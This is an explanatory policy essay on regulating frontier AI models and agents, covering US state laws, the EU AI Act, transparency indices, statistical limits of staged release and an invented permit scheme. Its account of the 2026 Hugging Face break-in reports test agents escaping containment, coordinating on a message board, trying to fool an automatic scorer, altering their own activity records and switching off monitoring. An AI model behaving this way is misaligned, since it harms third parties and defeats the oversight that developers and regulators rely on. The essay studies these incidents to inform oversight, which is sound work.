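New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and the state later amended it to follow California's approach more closely. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, consider the remaining differences minor but meaningful. Illinois's governor signed a third such law on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it uses much the same definitions and thresholds as the other two. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, stress that it also requires a yearly independent audit.

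The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The state penalties and incident deadlines in the table come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Illinois dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

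| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Published | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Much the same | Much the same | Summary of training data, and under the code some summaries of risks and safeguards |
| Sent to government | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Includes incident reports and details of the company's ownership | Includes incident reports and details of the company's ownership | Under the code, the full framework, a risk report on each model and incident reports |
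| Redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security | Similar | Similar | Sensitive details left out of public summaries, but available to officials |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

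A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million per violation in California. Fines for several violations could add up, but if a launch is worth billions, the risk to the company's reputation probably matters more than the Californian fines.

The EU also relies more on companies reporting privately to officials. Under the code, a developer normally sends its risk report to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval, but the European Commission can later restrict or recall the model. Officials can therefore compare the report with what happens after release, while the public sees much less. California gives the public more to read but doesn't routinely show officials the passages that companies redact.

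CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the EU rules cover more models than any US state law it examined, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The state laws concentrate on catastrophes. In California, for example, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that gave slightly harmful medical advice to millions of people would probably not qualify.

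### When the duty to disclose begins

California law requires a developer to publish a report on a new model by the time it "deploys" the model, which includes giving it to a single outside company. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. Partners in a project like Glasswing use the model to secure their own software, so the developer would probably have to publish the report at that stage, before releasing the model to the general public. This is one of the law's strengths, since the public can learn of a risk while few people have access to the model.

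The rules are weaker for later versions of a model. A developer must report again when it has "substantially modified" a model, but its own framework describes how it decides whether a change is big enough. For example, further training of GPT-5.6-Cyber raised the share of advanced cyber requests completed from 2% to 95%, which many outsiders would call substantial. OpenAI's delay in publishing a system card doesn't by itself show a breach, because the law lets a developer put the required information in another document.

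California also defines the incidents that developers must report narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A developer could therefore have a dangerous model's weights stolen and have no duty under this law to tell the state until someone was hurt.

One category, deception of the developer by its model, requires no injury and is defined much as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. If an agent broke into another company's computers without causing injuries or enormous financial loss, the developer would probably have to report the incident only if it met this definition. Developers would not have to report many of the most useful warnings, which are comparable to near misses in aviation.

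According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft Great American AI Act would have required reports of some incidents that caused no harm, but it left out deception by models. A better definition of a reportable incident would include both. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The public will learn little from the reports the state does receive. California exempts them from its public records law, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that the state must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by January 2027. Confidentiality may make companies franker about what went wrong, but customers won't be able to tell from an anonymised summary whether they use the model involved.

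### How much developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The 2025 edition used 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company built its model, what the model could do and how people used it. The average score across 13 companies was 41, compared with 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and companies, so the lower average may overstate any decline in transparency.

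The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 30 widely used agents. Its researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each from public sources and invited the developers to correct them. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents that they considered most autonomous, only four had a published evaluation of their safety as agents.

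Those results are poor, but both indices describe 2025, before California's law took effect. They also measure what companies publish, so a company could test carefully in private and still score badly, or have a dangerous model and still score well.

Early complaints about disclosure show how much developers' obligations depend on definitions. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its usual report on a model. Sixty British politicians later accused it of breaking commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google had called the release experimental and said it was honouring its commitments. Under California's current definition of deployment, the "experimental" label would be a weak excuse.

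In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyber capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required models with that rating to have safeguards to stop them from acting against their developer's intentions, and that OpenAI hadn't put these in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

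The dispute was possible only because OpenAI had published both its rating and its framework. The Midas Project would have had less basis for its challenge if the framework had been vaguer. Such groups also cannot take the matter to court themselves, because only California's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties. The attorney general would have to decide whether to accept a company's interpretation of its own framework.

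### What candour costs

Developers may fear that rivals and critics will use their disclosures against them, and the case of Mythos gives this fear some support. Anthropic publicised the model's hacking ability in April, and CSIS reports that this ability prompted the White House to consider reviewing models before release. In June the government's export-control order interrupted access to Mythos and Fable. By then OpenAI had begun offering security teams its more open alternative.

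But Anthropic also gained from the announcement. A model that can find flaws in every major operating system is impressive as well as dangerous, and some of the world's largest technology companies signed up to use it. Because disclosing a model's hacking ability can also advertise it, this case provides little evidence about whether developers would be as open about failures with no commercial appeal, such as an agent that ignores its instructions or safeguards that are easy to defeat.

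For those failures, much of the disadvantage comes from rivals' freedom to stay silent, so a law that applies to every large developer reduces the disadvantage. OpenAI seems willing to accept such duties if its competitors have them too. In June it proposed that Congress write the state disclosure laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI may have motives besides fairness, since a single federal law would also spare it from stricter state rules.

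Developers have accepted some duties more readily than others. CSIS found that the bills that became law mostly required what leading companies already did. New York legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and California legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 and then removed it. Companies may have objected to the expense and to giving outsiders access, but an outside evaluator can also reveal what a company would have left out of its own summary.

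A general duty to publish removes only part of the disadvantage, because developers that test more find more to report. As with crash reports, a journalist who only counted failures would make the more careful company look worse. California could make the comparison fairer by requiring developers to run some standard tests and to publish how many tests they ran in total.

Some customers already reward openness. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers in the 2025 transparency index, sell mainly to businesses, which often need product documentation before they can buy. Consumers seldom ask for a system card, so a company that sells to them gains less by publishing a frank one.

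Openness can also help attackers, who may learn from a detailed report which safeguards failed and how. When Mythos found flaws in other companies' software, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash for many that were still unrepaired. A hash is a short code computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had them in April. A developer could do the same with a dangerous test result by giving the regulator the full report at once, publishing its hash, and releasing the details after fixing the problem. The hash would prevent the developer from changing the result unnoticed in the meantime.

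## What changes when the product acts on its own

Most of the duties described so far begin when a developer releases a model. An agent can do damage earlier, while its developer is still testing it. After release, it can also fail in ways too rare for a trial to reveal.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval is workable because the FDA can define the product, identify the companies that make it, see when a test is under way and measure the harms it is looking for. Insurers and doctors also help, because a company would struggle to sell an unapproved drug through them unnoticed. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet.

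The first difficulty is defining the product. Anyone with enough access can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and either change can make it more dangerous, so the regulator has to decide which changes create a new product. These changes also make evidence harder to pool. The FDA can combine evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but an incident with one version of an agent may reveal little about a version with different tools. The company that adapts a model often knows less about it than the company that trained it, and may be less able to test whether its changes are safe.

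Regulators also know much less about what could go wrong with a frontier model than with a drug. Doctors have long known that drugs can damage the liver, and a trial can estimate how often a particular drug does so. Nobody can list the harms a frontier model might cause, let alone estimate their probabilities. Testers mostly find the failures they thought to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the failure of bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis to include a steep enough fall in house prices. Models may also behave better under test than in use, so a developer can honestly report every result and still misjudge the risk.

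Finally, a drug that fails its trials usually sits on a shelf and harms nobody, but the risks of an AI model can spread even if its developer decides not to release it. Thieves could copy the model, or another laboratory could build a similar one in a country with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that agreement between countries matters more for AI than for drugs. They see one advantage for regulators, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners may notice it.

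They don't reject approval altogether. They think it works because the regulator can both require tests and refuse the product, and each power strengthens the other. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company wants the regulator's goodwill for its next application. An AI developer that releases several models a year would have to return to the regulator even more often, and a lie about one model could delay several launches.

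Carpenter and Ezell would develop such a system gradually. Regulators could first use registration, reporting duties and incident databases to learn which harms occur and how to measure them. American drug law developed similarly. A 1906 law let the government remove drugs already on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof that they worked in 1962. *Certified Safe*, which supports approval for AI, also calls for some groundwork before regulators apply it to frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell admit that going slowly is dangerous because the world may find it hard to recover from the most severe harms.

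The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is more favourable to the FDA's approach. According to Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons*, the report proposes that regulators apply the FDA's principles for high-risk medical devices to foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. Devices are a better comparison than drugs in one respect, because the FDA already has change plans for software that its maker will update. The institute also wants regulators to consider where people use a system, how competent they are and whether they can opt out.

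*Safe before sale* points out that the FDA approves a developer's test protocols and judges the results. An AI regulator with that power would get the same advance notice of tests that makes failed drug trials hard to hide. Agents fall between foundation models and finished applications, for which the AI Now Institute prefers FDA-style review. A regulator can specify an agent's tools and users, as it could for an application, but the underlying model can still do many other things.

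### How many clean tasks prove an agent safe

Staged approval assumes that a small release will reveal problems before a large one. Whether it does depends on how rare the problems are.

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction *p* of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set that chance at 5%:

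(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3.

After *n* tasks without a failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim that an agent fails less than once in a million tasks, a developer needs about three million tasks without a failure. If the agent fails once, the total rises to about 4.7 million.

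In the next table's hypothetical example, a developer first lets an agent do 100,000 tasks for selected users, then releases it to everyone, after which it does 10 million tasks a day.

| The agent fails once in | Chance of at least one failure in the limited release | Average failures after full release |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks | Almost 100% | 10,000 a day |
| 100,000 tasks | 63% | 100 a day |
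| 1 million tasks | 10% | 10 a day |
| 100 million tasks | 0.1% | One every ten days |

An agent that fails once in a million tasks would have a 90% chance of completing its trial without a failure, and would fail ten times a day once deployed.

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) found the same problem with driverless cars. The cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. Even on aggressive assumptions, they estimated that the fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. The rule of three gives a similar answer. There is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse. Even if the cars had no crashes in the 50,000 miles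 that California requires at each stage, that would show only that they crash less than once in about 17,000 miles.

Common crashes are easier to measure. In an exchange between safety engineers, Peter Bishop calculated from the same research that a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year, would be enough to compare overall crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, added that the cars would have to encounter the same conditions as human drivers, and as often.

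Agents in a limited release seldom meet that condition. Developers choose partners who are more careful than the average customer, and criminals have little reason to study a product with few users. The tasks may not be independent either. Copies of an agent share weaknesses, so one malicious web page can defeat thousands of them at once. The copies may also influence one another.

Another engineer argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that it is more realistic to ask how much safe driving adds to people's existing confidence. Suppose earlier tests leave a regulator 90% sure that an agent never makes a particular error, with a 10% chance that it makes the error an average of once per 100,000 tasks. After 100,000 clean tasks, the regulator should lower that 10% to about 4%. A regulator that started at 50% should lower it only to 27%. Evidence from before release therefore still matters, and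 if the developer hid a bad result at that stage, a modest number of clean tasks won't correct the regulator's mistake.

Limited release works well for harms that are fairly common, quickly visible and reversible, such as duplicate payments or files that a user can restore from a backup. It works badly for slow harms, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. Regulators can't safely use it to discover rare catastrophes, because a trial will probably miss them and can reveal one only if it happens.

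Regulators need evidence about the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Testers can check in a sealed system whether an agent could cause one, try to defeat its safeguards, and study near misses. Regulators can also limit what an agent is able to do, which is often easier than proving how rarely it will cause a catastrophe.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The dates before November in this table come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

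| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own agents were responsible |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | A technical account of the attack |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at a security conference | The agents had coordinated on a message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page report |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit | A 91-page report on the agents' behaviour |
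| 16 November | California's attorney general | A lawsuit alleging many more incidents than OpenAI had made public |

OpenAI didn't know its own agents were responsible when Hugging Face announced the break-in. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later an internal alert went off, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents. By then the worst of the attack had been over for a week. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

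Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face had thought the intruders were after the answers to a test, but the investigators concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked in order to fool it.

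The agents had also made small alterations to their own activity records, which Wijk and colleagues found in about 7% of the records they assessed. The agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people, but the altered records could also have misled a regulator that relied on them.

The investigation shows what outsiders can learn when a developer gives them access. OpenAI didn't pay METR or Redwood, and it shared more than a thousand full records. It provided a more complete set in mid-August, after the investigators had pointed out gaps (METR, 2026). But the investigation focused on about a week in July and didn't cover earlier incidents during training or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. The investigators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important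 to their conclusions.

### California's lawsuit

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. If that is right, OpenAI resembled the drug companies that told the FDA much more than they told doctors. But the state got this information after opening an investigation and serving a subpoena. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its inquiries.

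The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it experiments with models, and that it ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI acknowledges in its own report that the agents ran without the same safeguards as its public products. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a company spokesperson who said that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had made a transparent effort to understand and fix the problem. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

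California is suing OpenAI under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $265,000. A court could count violations in other ways, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, which might cost far more.

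### Moving the gate inside the company

The model that mainly drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A law requiring approval only at release would not have covered it, however strict its standard. A duty to disclose known dangers would also have done little during the attack, because OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack.

OpenAI staff said in August that the activity leading up to the break-in had begun in May. If the company had already been required to detect such incidents and report them to a regulator, someone outside the company might have asked for a stronger barrier before July. That is far from certain, since a busy regulator could also have missed the signs.

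Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, for some later modifications or for running a big data centre. A regulator could approve the conditions for testing dangerous agents rather than each run, including how the developer isolates the agents, who watches them and how quickly staff can stop them. The developer could then run as many tests as it liked under those conditions. The agents would have to be unable to tamper with the monitoring system. According to Boone, the complaint cites OpenAI's report in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

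OpenAI replied that other companies have the same problem, which is an argument for a rule that applies to all of them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically. It would prefer that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

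If developers needed approval for internal testing, they would also be tempted to hide incidents, because they could lose the ability to do research if they reported an escape. A regulator could reduce this temptation by treating a contained escape attempt as useful information and penalizing only poor containment or concealment.

### Certificates for degrees of autonomy

A regulator could also control agents after testing by licensing how independently they may act. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that a single standard for all agents would create needless barriers for simple ones or leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of more independent ones.

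*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which ranks agents by the role left to the user, proposes "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. A government agency, a non-profit or a company could issue it. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is like a safety case but limited to the claim that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The issuer would then run its own private tests.

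The developer would have to renew the certificate if it gave the agent a new tool or used it in a new setting, although small changes could get a quicker review. This would address a gap in California's vehicle permits, which usually let a car company replace its driving software without asking for approval. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before dealing with the agent.

To find an agent's level, testers would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it didn't reach the pass mark, they would repeat the tasks with a person who could only approve or reject its actions, then give that person a larger role each time until the agent passed. The level would depend on how much help it needed. This seems to mix up what an agent can do alone with what its developer lets it do alone, which the paper treats separately. A very capable agent might pass without help and get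 the top level, even though its developer had built it to ask permission before every purchase.

A certificate based on the user's role also can't measure danger by itself. In the paper's example, an agent that processes calculations all day without supervision is highly autonomous, but it can't do much harm if a calculator is its only tool. An agent that needs one click of approval to make money may be about as risky as one that needs none. A permit should therefore limit an agent's tools as well as its independence.

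Certificates would make developers reveal an agent's tools and instructions, which customers often can't see. But a developer that wants to prove its agent always asks before acting has a reason to leave out the times it didn't. The issuer's private tests might catch some of these failures, though a short test is unlikely to find rare ones.

### A four-step permit: an illustration

This permit and all its numbers are invented. It covers an agent that pays suppliers' bills for small companies. Its first step is internal testing by the developer, well before release.

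| Step | Powers | Required disclosures | Evidence for promotion | Triggers for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed test | Pays fake bills from fake accounts, with no internet access | Each planned test before it starts, every result, and any attempt to get out | 30,000 clean payments, no escape when outside testers attack the seal, and monitors that catch 60 out of 60 staged violations | An escape or a monitoring failure stops all tests |
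| 2. Proposals | Reads real bills at 20 companies, where staff make the payments | Known weaknesses, to the regulator and customers, and monthly lists of errors and near misses | 30,000 proposals with no serious error, and staff who spot nearly all the false bills planted among them | A payment without approval sends it back to step 1 |
| 3. Small payments | Pays known suppliers of 500 companies up to $500 a time, with a day to cancel | Totals of payments and errors, any change to the model or tools, and incidents within 72 hours | 300,000 payments with no serious error, checked against bank records | A serious error that nobody cancels in time sends it back to step 2 |
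| 4. Larger payments | Pays new suppliers too, up to $10,000 a time, for any company | The same, plus a public summary and a yearly audit by someone the regulator chooses | None, but the developer must renew the permit every year | A pattern of serious errors sends it back to step 3 |

By the rule of three, the evidence from steps 1 and 2 supports an error rate below one in 10,000, and that from step 3 supports a rate below one in 100,000. The 60 staged violations show that monitors probably miss fewer than one in 20. If the 500 companies together make 10,000 payments a day, step 3 takes at least 30 days. Proving a rate below one in a million would take 300 days. The regulator can accept the weaker proof because each mistake is small and customers have a day to cancel it.

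A further rule would apply at every step after the first. If the developer reports an error promptly and can fix it, the agent keeps its current powers while the developer fixes it and restarts the count. If the developer hides an error, the agent returns to step 1. The rule is meant to make reporting an error less harmful to the developer than hiding it. Suppose the agent pays a false bill during step 3. Reporting it may delay promotion by a month, while hiding it puts all 500 customers at risk. Discovery is also likely because banks keep their own records, which neither the developer nor the agent can alter.

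The permit would fail partly because evidence from one step may not apply to the next, where the agent has different powers. Fraudsters gain little by studying an agent that pays known suppliers $500 at a time, but they have much more reason to attack one that can send $10,000 to strangers. The clean record from step 3 wouldn't show how well the agent could resist such attacks.

A limit on each payment also doesn't cap the total. If one malicious instruction reached every copy of the agent, 10,000 payments of $500 could cost customers $5 million in a day. The regulator could add a daily limit, but a limit low enough to contain such an attack might make the agent useless to ordinary customers.

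Updates are also a problem, because a new model might have to restart at step 2. At 1,000 proposals a day, it would need two months to get back to step 4, so a developer that replaced its model every two months would never stay there. The regulator could approve some updates in advance, as the FDA does for devices, but it would then have to decide how different a model can be before its predecessor's record no longer counts.

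Human approval in step 2 may also be weaker than it looks, because staff who know the regulator is planting false bills will probably read more carefully during the trial than a year later.

The permit suits an agent that pays bills because its job is narrow, its errors can be measured in money, and outsiders keep a record of the payments. An agent that writes and runs software lacks these limits because it can build tools that its permit doesn't list. Demotion also wouldn't work for an agent that runs on downloaded open weights.
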